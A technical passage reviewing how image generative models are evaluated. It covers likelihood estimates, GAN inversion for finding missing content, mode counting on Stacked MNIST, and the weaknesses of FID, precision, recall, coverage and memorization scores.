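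Wu and colleagues tested how much the choice of noise variance matters by choosing the best variance separately for each image. The result is not a proper probability model, but it gives an upper bound on how much a better choice of noise could help, provided that the noise is equally strong in every direction. On validation digits, GAN-50 gained 79 nats and GAN-10 gained 52, both much less than the amounts by which they trailed the VAEs.

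Noise that varies from pixel to pixel can have a much larger effect. When Wu and colleagues trained a VAE to predict a separate variance for each pixel, it scored at least 2,200 nats, more than twice the figure for VAE-50. They note that such a model can raise its score by learning that pixels at the edge of an MNIST image are always nearly black. Two models' likelihoods are therefore comparable only if the models use the same kind of noise.

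*Evaluating Lossy Compression Rates of Deep Generative Models* (Huang, Makhzani and colleagues, 2020) avoids choosing a single noise level. It measures how closely a generator can match real images when limited information is available to choose the seed. With almost no information, the output is close to a random sample, and with a lot, it is the closest image the generator can make. Plotting the error against the amount of information gives a rate–distortion curve. The intermediate distributions of annealed importance sampling provide the points, so the whole curve takes about as much computation as estimating a single likelihood.

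Huang and colleagues tested the curve on a real version of the 99% noise example. They took a VAE trained on MNIST and drew nearly all of its seeds from a much wider distribution, which made most samples garbage. The likelihood hardly changed, but the error at low information rates rose sharply. But the curve was not always reliable. When they blurred the VAE's output, its error at low rates fell, because blurry images are on average closer to other images in pixel distance.

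### The cost for larger images

Wu and colleagues used 10,000 stages, each proposing one move of the seed in ten smaller steps. With 16 runs, that comes to 1.6 million passes through the network for one image, or 1.6 billion for 1,000 images. This was feasible for small networks generating 28 by 28 pixel digits. A generator of high-resolution faces needs far more computation per pass, and may also need more stages because fewer seeds come close to any particular photograph.

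Huang and colleagues extended the method to GANs trained on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels. They found that four types of GAN had almost identical curves when their latent vectors were the same length. This length mattered more than the training method, so comparing likelihoods without controlling for it could be misleading.

### When images outside the data get high densities

A model's average likelihood on held-out images does not show what density it gives to other images. *What makes an image realistic?* (Theis, 2024) illustrates the problem with a coin slightly biased towards heads. The most probable sequence is heads every time, but anyone who saw it would suspect a fault. If the chance of heads is 51%, a run of 1,000 heads is about 300 million times as probable as any particular sequence with the expected 510 heads.

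In a model of Gaussian static with 784 pixels, the image with the highest density is a uniform grey. Its log-density is about 392 nats higher than a typical sample's, although the model will almost never produce it. A high density is therefore poor evidence that an image is realistic, even when the model is perfect.

Looking for images with typical densities instead of high ones does not solve this. With a fair coin, every sequence of the same length is equally probable, so the probability cannot distinguish a run of heads from an ordinary mixture of heads and tails. Theis points out that these measures assume the image came from the model's distribution, which is what one wants to find out. The same problem affects GANs once they have a density, and Friedman and Weiss have examined it in modern GANs.

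Density also depends on how the data are represented. Digital images store each pixel value as a whole number, usually from 0 to 255. A continuous model can reach an arbitrarily high likelihood, even on test images, by placing arbitrarily narrow spikes at these values. Theis and colleagues recommend adding uniform noise to each pixel value, with a width equal to the step between values. This makes the score a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the original whole-number image.

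### Invisible detail worth hundreds of nats

Even with a sound procedure, the likelihood of an image depends heavily on fine pixel detail. *Breaking the Likelihood–Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts* (Esfandiari, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this by combining EDM, a diffusion model that produces better-looking images, with VDM, one that has a better likelihood. The combined model uses EDM for most of the denoising, which determines the overall structure, and switches to VDM when the remaining noise is almost imperceptible.

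On CIFAR-10, EDM alone scored 3.21 bits per dimension, where lower is better. Using VDM for only the last 4% of the noise range improved the score to 3.09, a gain of about 255 nats per image. That gain is nearly as large as the difference between GAN-10 and GAN-50, but people could hardly see the change that produced it. A difference of several hundred nats may therefore reflect either a large gap in what a model can produce or only better statistics for the faintest pixel noise, and the number alone does not show which.

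### Do researchers with a likelihood still look at samples?

Recent papers on models that provide a likelihood, or a bound on one, still evaluate their samples separately. In *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) present TarFlow, an invertible model that was the first to score below 3 bits per dimension on 64 by 64 pixel ImageNet images. Flow++, a leading model of 2019, scored 3.69, so this is an improvement of nearly 6,000 nats per image. Zhai and colleagues also report FID and show selected samples.

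TarFlow is trained with different noise for measuring likelihood and for producing good-looking samples. For likelihood, the training images get uniform noise with a standard deviation of about 0.002, on a scale from −1 to 1. For samples, they get Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05, which is then removed from the generated images. Sampling also uses guidance, which reduces diversity somewhat. The published likelihood therefore measures a different distribution from the one that produced the published pictures.

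Papers on TarFlow's successors and rivals compare models largely by sample quality. *SRC-Flow* (2026) ranks invertible models by FID and shows examples at two resolutions. *MIMFlow* (2026) adds precision, recall and the Inception Score, which rewards recognisable and varied images. *Normalizing Flow Maps* (2026) reports FID and Feature Likelihood Divergence, a score based on image features. Its models scored better on both than a version of the same architecture trained to maximise likelihood.

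Papers on diffusion models often report both likelihood and FID. *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* gives bits per dimension and FID for the same models. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) concentrates on likelihood but includes FID "for completeness", and reports that models with better likelihoods often have slightly worse FID. Kumar et al. (2025), in *Loss Functions in Diffusion Models*, found the same conflict when they compared training objectives. In two of the model setups, the objective that bounds the likelihood gave a worse FID than a reweighted version of it.

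*When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026), a study of combining several diffusion models, calls it "generally accepted" that high likelihood need not mean better samples. Likelihoods are also not always comparable between models. *Likelihood Matching for Diffusion Models* (2025) cautions that its likelihoods are calculated differently from those of other diffusion models.

*Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising* (2026), which presents a successor to TarFlow, attributes part of its model's remaining FID gap behind diffusion models to a small number of collapsed samples. Such a fault would barely change the model's likelihood. If 1% of a model's samples were failures and the rest were perfect, its held-out log-likelihood would fall by at most about 0.01 nats.

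## Which real images can a generator not produce?

Samples, interpolation paths and latent directions show only images that the generator can make. To find out what it leaves out, researchers compare how often things appear in real and generated images, or search for a seed that reproduces a particular real photograph. Latent recovery uses the same search to test for copying, by comparing the errors on training and held-out photographs. For coverage, the size of the errors matters more than the gap between the two sets.

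### Counting beds, curtains and people

In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) counted the objects in images from three GANs. All three had trained on bedroom photographs from LSUN, a large collection of pictures sorted by type of scene. The method has four steps:

1. Generate 10,000 images and draw 10,000 real photographs at random.
2. Run both sets through a segmentation network, which labels every pixel with one of 336 object classes, such as bed, curtain or person.
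3. Add up the area that each class covers in each image.
4. Compare the average areas in the two sets.

WGAN-GP, the oldest of the three GANs, underrepresented beds, curtains and cushions. StyleGAN matched the photographs on those classes but still produced too few doors, wardrobes and people.

To summarize the differences in one number, Bau and colleagues defined the Fréchet Segmentation Distance,

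FSD = ‖μ_g − μ_t‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_t − 2(Σ_gΣ_t)^½).

Here μ_g and μ_t list the average area of each class in the generated and training images. The matrices Σ_g and Σ_t record how much the areas vary and which classes tend to occur together. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. FID applies the same formula to the features of a vision network.

| Compared with real bedrooms | FSD |
|---|---|
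| WGAN-GP | 428.4 |
| Progressive GAN | 85.2 |
| StyleGAN | 22.6 |
| A second random sample of real bedrooms | 5.57 |

The last row shows the distance expected by chance. StyleGAN's distance is about four times as large, so its distribution differs from the real one, but far less than WGAN-GP's does.

The single number gives little weight to small objects because it squares the differences in area. If beds cover 30% of the average photograph and a generator makes them a tenth too small, the difference is 3 percentage points. If lamps cover 0.5% and the generator never draws one, the difference is half a point, which is 36 times smaller when squared. Comparing areas class by class is therefore more useful for finding omissions. For the face generator, a segmentation network that recognises glasses would quickly reveal that they were missing.

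A segmentation network can count only the classes it was trained to recognise. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) instead used 32,000 concepts that a sparse autoencoder had learned without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a network that describes an image's features as a combination of a few entries from a long list, and many of these entries correspond to recognisable things. The researchers used four text-to-image diffusion models to generate images from the captions of 10,000 photographs, then compared each concept's average strength in the real and generated images.

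Bohacek and colleagues found that bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents were heavily underrepresented in generated images, while palm trees and wooden backgrounds were overrepresented. Rare concepts tended to have the largest errors. Some omissions were specific to one model. For example, Kandinsky left out a cooking pan that the other three models drew correctly. But captions seldom mention everything in a photograph, so some of the differences come from the captions rather than the models. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses any concept that the underlying features represent poorly, and that 10,000 images may be too few for the rarest concepts.

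### Photographs that the later layers cannot reproduce

The segmentation network may detect few people in the generated images either because the generator leaves them out or because it draws them too badly for the network to recognise. To distinguish these explanations, Bau and colleagues took photographs that contained people and looked for the closest images the generator could make.

Searching for the seed directly did not work. On a progressive GAN with 15 layers, the search could not accurately recover even images that the generator had made itself, so failing to recover a photograph would not have shown that the generator could not produce it. The solution was to split the generator in two. The early layers turn the seed into an intermediate representation r, a much longer list of numbers, and the later layers turn r into an image. The search then looked for the best r instead of the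 best seed.

If a seed produces an image, the early layers turn that seed into some r, and the later layers turn that r into the image. The later layers can therefore make every image that the whole generator can. So if no r can produce an image, no seed can either.

Even when some r produces an image, there may be no seed that does. In one toy generator, the early layers turn a seed z into the pair (z, z), and the later layers replace negative numbers with zero. No r produces (−1, 3), so no seed does either. The later layers can produce (1, 3) from r = (1, 3), but the whole generator cannot, because its two outputs are always equal. A search over r would miss this omission, so the method can underestimate what a generator leaves out.

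The search itself works as follows:

1. Train an encoder, one layer at a time, to estimate the seed behind an image.
2. Run the estimated seed through the early layers, adding a small adjustment to each layer's output.
3. Choose the adjustments that make the final image most like the photograph, in both pixels and features, with a penalty for large adjustments.

The search recovered both the intermediate representation and the pixels of 100 generated images with correlations above 99%. Bau and colleagues therefore conclude that the search is unlikely to be the cause of large errors on photographs.

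When Bau and colleagues reconstructed photographs of churches, large human figures and the parallel lines of a fence disappeared. The generator drew the scene as though nobody had been there, rather than drawing distorted people. They point out that people are more common than fountains in the training photographs, yet the generator left out people, so rarity does not fully explain the omission. A generator trained on bedrooms also turned a dining table with a white tablecloth into something like a bed with a white sheet.

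The reasoning about the two layers is sound, but a failed search does not prove that no suitable r exists. The penalty keeps r close to representations that seeds produce, and the encoder learned only from generated images, which rarely contained large people. Finding r for a generated image is therefore an easier test of the search than finding it for a photograph of a crowd. The conclusion about people is convincing mainly because the object counts, which involve no search, also show too few people in generated images.

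### Herons that come back as different herons

Friedman and Weiss searched for seeds with a method that could recover images the generator had produced. They tested StyleGAN-XL, ReACGAN, BigGAN, a BigGAN trained with data augmentation, and StyleGAN2-ADA on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and photographs of animal faces. These are strong generators, with FIDs between 1.88 and 8.7. For each photograph, they generated about 500 images and adjusted the seed of the closest one for 500 to 750 steps. They repeated this about four times and kept the best result.

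Reconstructions of generated images were almost identical to the originals, but the error was about ten times as large for training photographs. When the photograph showed a bird, StyleGAN-XL's closest image was usually a realistic picture of a different bird.

A generator trained on blue herons was then tested on other images. Many photographs of sports cars had about the same error as the herons, even though the generator reproduced the background and left out the car. Plain blocks of colour and some photographs of house numbers had smaller errors than the herons.

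If a generator has learned where photographs of herons lie in the space of images, it should be able to match a new heron photograph more closely than a photograph of a car. Friedman and Weiss turned this into a classification test. With one generator per class, they searched for each generator's closest match to a test image and chose the class whose generator had the smallest error. For comparison, they used a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each test image the class of its closest training photograph. They liken this baseline to a generator that has memorized the training set and can produce nothing else.

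The GANs usually classified images less accurately than the baseline, even with LPIPS, a distance designed to match human judgments of similarity. Most GANs did worse than random guessing at detecting images from outside the training distribution (house numbers and plain colours), while the baseline with LPIPS always did better than chance.

Part of the problem is that squared error penalises mismatched fine texture. If a reconstruction gets a photograph's layout right but its texture is unrelated, and the texture in each image has variance v, the average squared error is 2v. A heron among reeds has far more texture than a blurred house number, so its error will be larger even if the generator captures both layouts equally well. This also explains why plain colours are so easy. Texture is not the full explanation, since the GANs also did poorly with LPIPS.

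These results concern individual photographs rather than kinds of image. The heron generator makes herons, but not the ones in the photographs. Friedman and Weiss consider mode collapse largely solved in modern GANs, judging by the GANs' FIDs. They argue that GANs misrepresent almost all parts of the distribution instead of leaving a few out.

### What can a failed search prove?

Pividori, Grinblat and Uzal (2019) prove in *Exploiting GAN Internal Capacity for High-Quality Reconstruction of Natural Images* that a perfect generator could reproduce almost every real image. The images a generator cannot make have a total probability of zero under the generated distribution, so they must also have zero probability under the real distribution if the two are identical. If the generator cannot produce a substantial share of real photographs, the two distributions differ.

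An exact match is too strict a standard for any GAN, because sensor noise is enough to prevent it from reproducing a photograph exactly. StyleGAN-XL's seeds also hold only 64 numbers, according to *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025). If herons, reeds, water and light vary in more than 64 independent ways, the generator can't exactly reproduce most photographs of them, however well it is trained. The size of the error is therefore more informative than the fact that it is not zero.

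The answer also depends on whether the search covers seeds or the output of a later layer. By searching BigGAN's seeds, Pividori and colleagues reproduced 1,000 generated images almost exactly, but for real photographs they found only images with related content. They reconstructed photographs well when they instead searched the output of the first layer, which has at least ten times as many numbers as the seed. They argue against treating a failed seed search as evidence that the generator cannot model something, because its later layers often can.

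This objection is more about why an image is missing than whether it is missing. If no seed produces the input the later layers need to draw an image, that image will never appear among random samples, so it still counts as missing for coverage. The results do suggest that the two generators have different faults. BigGAN's later layers could draw much that no seed makes them draw, whereas the progressive GAN's later layers apparently could not draw large people at all.

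*Image2StyleGAN* (Abdal, Qin and Wonka, 2019) shows that a wider search can reproduce images unlike those the generator was trained on. StyleGAN normally supplies the same vector of 512 numbers to each of 18 layers. Abdal and colleagues let the search choose a different vector for each layer, 9,216 numbers in total. A generator trained only on human faces then reproduced cats, dogs, paintings and cars reasonably well. With one shared vector, the search did not give reasonable results. In interpolations between non-face images of different kinds, the outlines of human faces appeared in the middle frames.

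It would be wrong to conclude that this generator covers the distribution of cars. *Near Perfect GAN Inversion* (2022) goes further and alters the generator slightly for each photograph, which is useful for editing but reveals little about the original network. To measure coverage, Friedman and Weiss rightly searched only the space of seeds, because random samples come from there. They also avoided a trained encoder. *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network (II)* (2018) warns that an encoder can itself overfit, so its errors may not reflect the generator's.

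Reconstruction errors are more useful for judging coverage when averaged over groups of photographs. *Inclusive GAN* (2020) does this for StyleGAN2 with 30,000 CelebA photographs, grouped by facial attribute. A high average for people with glasses would suggest that the generator handles glasses badly. The average could also be high because glasses add fine detail, so it helps to check how many random samples include glasses too.

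There is little comparable evidence for the newest GANs. Huang and colleagues' R3GAN lacks features that make inversion easy, and they evaluate it with other measures. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2025) reports an FID of 2.18 on ImageNet for a GAN that makes each image in one step. A low FID alone does not show that a GAN can reproduce real photographs, because StyleGAN-XL had an FID of 1.94 in Friedman and Weiss's tests and could not reproduce them. Hyun and colleagues' GAN generates compressed codes that a separate decoder turns into pictures, so, as with the later layers discussed above, it cannot produce any image that the decoder cannot produce.

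### Why StyleGAN-XL scored −7.27 bits per dimension

The distance from a real image to the closest generated image does not measure how often the generator makes similar images. Friedman and Weiss therefore also estimated likelihoods, using added noise and annealed importance sampling as Wu and colleagues had done. They report log-likelihoods, so higher is better, unlike the bits per dimension quoted earlier.

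| Model | Training set | Log-likelihood (bits per dimension) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL | CIFAR-10 | −7.27 | 1.88 |
| BigGAN with augmentation | CIFAR-10 | −6.68 | 8.7 |
| DDPM++ (diffusion) | CIFAR-10 | −2.99 | 2.92 |
| StyleGAN-XL | ImageNet | −7.29 | 1.94 |
| VDM (diffusion) | ImageNet | −3.4 | – |

StyleGAN-XL had a better FID than the diffusion model on CIFAR-10, but its likelihood was lower by about 9,100 nats per image. By this measure, StyleGAN-XL, one of the best GANs for CIFAR-10, was barely better than a model of pure static, which makes all 256 brightness levels equally likely at every pixel and would score −8 bits per brightness value.

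The added noise accounts for much of this. Friedman and Weiss set its variance to the average squared reconstruction error on training photographs, which was 0.018 for StyleGAN-XL on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a typical error of 13% of the range from black to white. The density of an image is an average of Gaussian terms, so it cannot exceed the Gaussian's peak. With the usual conversion to 256 brightness levels, the highest possible score is

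½ · log₂(1/(2π · 0.018)) − 8 ≈ −6.4.

Even a photograph that the generator reproduced exactly could not score higher, so no result for StyleGAN-XL could have come near −2.99. Reconstructions with the average error would score 0.7 lower, at about −7.15, close to the reported figure. The likelihood is therefore largely the reconstruction error in another form. Fainter noise would raise the ceiling but penalize the errors more heavily, so the noise level is not unfair. The gap is real, but it mostly measures how poorly the GAN matches individual photographs pixel by pixel, and it is not evidence that whole kinds of image are missing.

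Friedman and Weiss used 500 stages of annealed importance sampling, compared with Wu and colleagues' 10,000, and found that most estimates had settled with 500. A longer run could not have raised the score above the ceiling anyway. They also found that the heron generator gave house numbers higher likelihoods than herons, and that scores fell as local contrast rose. Earlier researchers had found that models with exact likelihoods can also give higher likelihoods to images from outside their training set, so the problem is not unique to GANs.

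A further test compared the scores of training photographs with those of generated images. For every GAN, the photographs' average score lay outside the range that would contain 95% of averages over 50 generated images. This test avoids comparing different types of model, but it is fair only if the generated images included the added noise. Without the noise, they would score about 0.7 bits per dimension higher than true samples from the noisy model, and the photographs would look unusual by comparison.

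### Counting modes when all of them are known

Researchers also test GANs on artificial data whose modes they can list. The standard example is Stacked MNIST. Each image consists of three random handwritten digits, one each in the red, green and blue channels, which gives 1,000 equally common combinations. A classifier identifies the three digits in each generated image, and researchers count how many combinations appear.

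They also measure how evenly the combinations appear. If qᵢ is the share of generated images that show combination i, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal shares is

KL = Σ qᵢ · log(1000 · qᵢ).

The KL divergence is 0 when all 1,000 combinations are equally common and log 1,000, about 6.9, when only one appears. Multiplying 1,000 by e^(−KL) gives an effective number of combinations. The first two columns of numbers below come from Huang and colleagues.

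| Generator | Combinations found | KL | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 99 | 3.40 | 33 |
| StyleGAN2 | 940 | 0.42 | 657 |
| PacGAN | 992 | 0.28 | 756 |
| R3GAN | 1,000 | 0.029 | 971 |

R3GAN's score may be almost as good as possible, because even a perfect generator would have a divergence of about 0.025 by chance in a sample of 20,000 images.

Huang and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to R3GAN's loss. In an ordinary GAN, the generator can succeed by moving all its images just past a single boundary between real and fake. R3GAN's discriminator scores each generated image relative to a real one, which in effect maintains a boundary near every real image. In a test with small networks and the same two stabilizing penalties, a generator trained with the ordinary loss produced 693 of the 1,000 combinations, while one trained with the relative loss produced them all.

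However, results from different papers are hard to compare. *PacGAN* reports that its method found all 1,000 combinations in every trial, not 992. *Diverse Image Generation via Self-Conditioned GANs* (2020) reports an average of 133 combinations for a plain GAN, whereas *AdaGAN* (2017) reports that simple GANs could produce all 1,000. *(αD, αG)-GANs* (2023) reports, from training runs with 100 random seeds per setting, that the count also depends on the learning rate and the length of training.

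A combination usually counts as found if it appears once. *Rethinking Generative Mode Coverage* (2019) sets a minimum of one hundredth of a mode's fair share in its tests on clusters of points. With 20,000 images and 1,000 modes, the fair share is 20 images, so the minimum would be 0.2 images and a single image would still be enough.

Classifier errors can hide a large omission. Suppose a generator never makes a red 7, and the classifier misreads 1% of the other red digits as 7s. About 200 of 20,000 images would then seem to contain a red 7, enough to make about 86 of the 100 missing combinations appear present. The classifier would count about 986 of the 1,000 combinations, and the divergence would be only about 0.07 before sampling error.

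The test also doesn't measure variety within each mode. A program that stored one picture of each digit and combined three at random would produce all 1,000 combinations in equal numbers. The birthday test would detect the repeated images with about 37 samples. Counting coarse modes has the same weakness on photographs. Liu and colleagues found that every method they tried produced all ten classes of CIFAR-10, although the FIDs ranged from 18 to 34.

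R3GAN's loss does not necessarily prevent this kind of collapse. Lin, Huang and Liu (2026), in *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs*, used it to train small networks on two-dimensional toy data, including a ring, and many seeds still gave nearly the same output. To counter this, they added a network that has to identify which seed produced each sample, which is impossible if the samples are all alike. On CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, adding this network raised the share of real images with a generated image nearby from 64% to 73%. With augmentation, the share was already 78% and hardly changed.

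## Do FID, precision and recall supply what the visual tests lack?

Lin and colleagues reported the share of real images that have a generated image nearby. This is one of several scores that compare a whole sample of generated images with a sample of real ones. To compute these scores, researchers pass both samples through a pretrained vision network and compare the two sets of feature vectors, so they do not have to judge pictures by eye or list the kinds of image in advance.

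### One number for two clouds

The most widely used of these scores is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It applies the formula of Bau and colleagues' segmentation distance to 2,048 features from Inception-v3, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. With r for real images and g for generated ones, the formula is:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_rΣ_g)^½).

An FID of zero means that the averages μ and covariances Σ match. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose this feature has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in real photographs. If a defect raises it by 1 in every generated image, the standard deviation is still 1 and the FID is 1² + 0² = 1. If the generator instead produces the same image every time, with a feature value of 0, the standard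 deviation is 0 and the FID is 0² + 1² = 1. The two scores are equal, so FID cannot distinguish varied images with a defect from a complete lack of variety.

Squaring the differences also gives little weight to rare kinds of image, as it does to small objects in the segmentation distance. Omitting a group that makes up 1% of faces adds only a hundredth as much to the first term as omitting an equally distinctive group that makes up 10%.

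### Balls around five real and five generated images

Precision and recall are meant to measure quality and variety separately. Both are computed by drawing a ball around each image in feature space, with a radius equal to the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the same set. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one real image's ball. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one generated image's ball.

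*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) proposed two alternatives that use only the balls around real images. Density is the number of these balls that a generated image falls in, averaged over all generated images and divided by k. Coverage is the share of the balls that contain at least one generated image.

For example, let k be 1 and suppose there is only one feature. The real images lie at 0, 4, 8, 30 and 35, and the last two show people with glasses. The generated images lie at 1, 3, 6, 7 and 15. The balls around the first three real images have a radius of 4, and those around the other two have a radius of 5.

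- Precision is 4/5, because only the image at 15 lies outside every real ball.
- Recall is 3/5, because no generated ball reaches the two people with glasses.
- Density is 8/5, because four generated images each lie in two real balls. It can therefore exceed 1.
- Coverage is 3/5, because the balls around the two people with glasses are empty.

Suppose the poor image at 15 moves to 22, even farther from the faces without glasses. Its nearest generated neighbour is at 7, so its ball has a radius of 15 and stretches from 7 to 37. That ball contains both people with glasses, so recall rises to 100%, although the generator still cannot draw glasses. Coverage stays at 3/5 because its balls do not depend on the generated images.

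### Tests with known faults

In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) tested the scores on samples with faults they had chosen. They used 50,000 real ImageNet photographs in place of generated images, so a sheet of images drawn from any of these samples would look realistic. They computed precision and recall from Inception features with k = 3.

| Sample | FID | Precision | Recall |
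|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 classes, equally common | 0.76 | 0.757 | 0.711 |
| Only 500 classes | 7.80 | 0.754 | 0.558 |
| Only 100 classes | 35.46 | 0.752 | 0.362 |
| All classes, but 100 of them make up 90% | 26.64 | 0.768 | 0.740 |
| 10,000 different photographs, five copies of each | 3.47 | 0.756 | 0.000 |

FID rose sharply both when classes were missing and when their proportions were wrong, faults that interpolation and latent directions would not reveal. Precision hardly changed, as it should, since every photograph is real.

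Recall fell as classes disappeared but rose slightly when most of them merely became rare. Photographs in a rare class lie farther apart, so the balls around them grow and can still cover the class. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, found the same weakness with artificial data. Recall passed a test in which nine of ten clusters disappeared one at a time but failed one in which all nine became rarer together, while coverage passed both tests.

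The recall of zero in the last row is an artefact. Each photograph's three nearest neighbours are copies of itself, so its ball has zero radius.

Even the first sample has a recall of only 0.711, so we should not expect a perfect generator to reach 1. For coverage, we can easily calculate the score to expect. A real image is uncovered only if its k nearest neighbours, among all the other real and generated images, are all real. With a perfect generator and samples of equal size, each neighbour is about equally likely to be real or generated. The expected coverage is therefore 1 − 1/2ᵏ, or 0.5 for k = 1 and 0.969 for k = 5.

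### Why a replayed training set scores so well

The photographs in these tests came from ImageNet's training set, so the first row also shows how well a generator could score by copying. In a similar test, Vashist and colleagues compared smaller samples of 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000 training photographs with the whole training set and got FIDs of 4.13, 1.37 and 0.85. In the same paper, BigGAN has an FID of 6.67 and StyleGAN-XL 2.09, so a generator that replayed 4% of its training set would appear better than either.

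Multiplying each of the three FIDs by its number of photographs gives between 41,000 and 43,000. Sampling error produces this pattern, because the expected squared error of an average is inversely proportional to the sample size. The scores therefore include almost no penalty for having few distinct images. The imaginary generator with 50,000 invented faces would also have an excellent FID if those faces were a random sample of the target distribution.

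FID can favour memorization even when the reference images are held-out photographs. *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization* (2020) reports that a memorized training set had an FID of 5.63 against test images, better than a GAN's 38.6. Precision, recall, density and coverage also fail to detect copying, because training photographs are real images and lie among the reference images in feature space. To detect copying, a score has to compare the generated images with both training and held-out images, as the relabelling test does.

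### Repairing the balls

A sparse region of real images can also inflate scores. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) reports a density of 2.28 for ACGAN-Mod, a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, and about 0.65 for each of three stronger models. When the researchers limited the size of the balls around real images, the other models' densities fell to about 0.2 and the GAN's fell to 0.00, because nearly all of its original score had come from oversized balls.

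A central point can also fall inside many balls. Vashist and colleagues placed five real points at the corners of a regular pentagon. Their six generated points were the corners of a larger, rotated pentagon and its centre. No generated point coincided with a real one, yet precision, recall and coverage were all 1, and the Fréchet distance was 0. The centre lies inside all five real balls, so it alone would give full coverage. *GICDM* (2026) calls such points hubs and warns that they inflate coverage scores.

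*CADMA* (2026) limits this effect by matching each generated image to at most one real image whose ball contains it. Its coverage score is the largest possible number of matches divided by the number of real images. A separate score counts generated images in regions that already have enough. The researchers tested the method on two sets of real CIFAR-10 images, gradually shifting one set from all ten classes to one. Ideally, coverage would have fallen steadily from 1 to 0.1. Ordinary coverage differed from this ideal by 0.239 on average, and the matched version by 0.039. In StyleGAN-XL's output, the method found too many red cars and no good match for real images of roosters or old-fashioned aircraft.

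However, matching does not require the generated images to differ from each other. Five copies of the pentagon's centre could each match a different corner and give a perfect score. *CADMA* normally uses k = 70, so a generator could replace dozens of similar but distinct images with copies of one picture and lose little coverage, though the birthday test would reveal the repetition.

Vashist and colleagues replace the balls with the average distance from each real image to its nearest generated one. In their tests, this distance rose both when classes were missing and when their proportions were wrong. To measure quality, they average the distance from each generated image to its nearest real one and count lower values as better. Nearest-neighbour checks use the same distance to look for copying, and exact copies of the reference images would get the best possible score, zero. On Inception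 features, a one-step generator called iMF averaged 10.50, a slightly better score than the 10.59 of real photographs.

### Which network supplies the features?

In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,000 people to tell real images from images generated by 41 models trained on four datasets. Diffusion models fooled people most often on three of the datasets, but GANs often had better FIDs.

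This mismatch could have occurred because the diffusion models' images were realistic but less varied. Stein and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with a separate measure of variety within each class. GigaGAN had a better FID than most of the diffusion models, although the variety of its images was much farther from that of the training photographs.

They attribute much of the problem to Inception-v3. In photographs of faces, the regions that most affected its score were typically outside the face. Replacing its features with those of DINOv2, a network trained on a large, varied collection of images without labels, brought the Fréchet distance largely into line with human judgments. But the new score still gave more weight to quality than to variety. A diffusion model with strong guidance still scored very well, although its images were visibly less varied.

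Vashist and colleagues' comparison of ImageNet generators shows how much the choice of network matters. Recall in this table uses DINOv2 features and k = 1, so it can't be compared with the earlier figures.

| Generator | FID | Fréchet distance with DINOv2 | Recall with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-XL (GAN) | 2.09 | 318 | 0.18 |
| DiT, 250 steps (diffusion) | 1.92 | 109 | 0.35 |
| Deng and colleagues' larger one-step model | 1.24 | 213 | 0.31 |
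| IMM, one step | 8.11 | 384 | 0.38 |
| JiT-H (diffusion or flow) | 1.65 | 80 | 0.40 |
| JiT-H, trained to lower its FID | 0.39 | 124 | 0.33 |

StyleGAN-XL and DiT have similar FIDs, but DiT's recall is almost twice as high. Recall separately measures how much of the real data a model misses, which FID and the visual tests do not. But higher recall does not necessarily mean better coverage. One-step IMM has higher recall than DiT despite much worse Fréchet distances, possibly because the nearest-neighbour balls around its poorer images are larger and so contain more real images.

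Deng and colleagues' model has a better FID than DiT, but its DINOv2 distance is about twice DiT's. Training JiT-H to lower its FID made its DINOv2 distance and recall worse, although the same training improved both for another generator, pMF-H. So a record FID may come from fitting Inception's features rather than from covering more of the data.

A ranking also needs differences larger than chance would produce. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained the same SiT model 25 times with different random seeds and evaluated ten samples from each version. FID ranged from 33.59 to 35.69. The standard deviation between training runs was 0.44, or 1.3%, about three times the standard deviation between samples from one trained model. They recommend treating any gap below 1.3% as inconclusive. That threshold is lenient when each of two models has been trained only once, because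 the difference between their FIDs has a standard deviation √2 times as large. The gap would have to exceed about 3.5% to be significant at the usual 5% level.

### M3-Score and a separate figure for copying

Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera (2026), in *M3-Score*, report quality, copying and coverage separately for generated medical scans. They take features from three layers of RadioDINO, a 12-layer network trained on about 1.35 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images:

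- Fidelity, from layer 12, compares the average similarity between real and generated images with the average similarity within each set. It is a distance, so lower is better.
- Memorization, from layer 9, is the share of generated images that lie unusually close to a real one. The threshold is the median distance from a real image to its nearest real neighbour.
- Coverage, from layer 4, is the score described above, with k = 5.

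They compared several sets of images with 500 real brain scans, each from a different patient. To test the memorization score, they also replaced half of a diffusion model's images with slightly noisy copies of those scans.

| Images | Fidelity distance | Memorization | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real scans of other patients | 0 | 0.478 | 0.970 |
| Diffusion model | 0.073 | 0.010 | 0.384 |
| Diffusion model, half replaced by copies | 0.017 | 0.506 | 0.982 |

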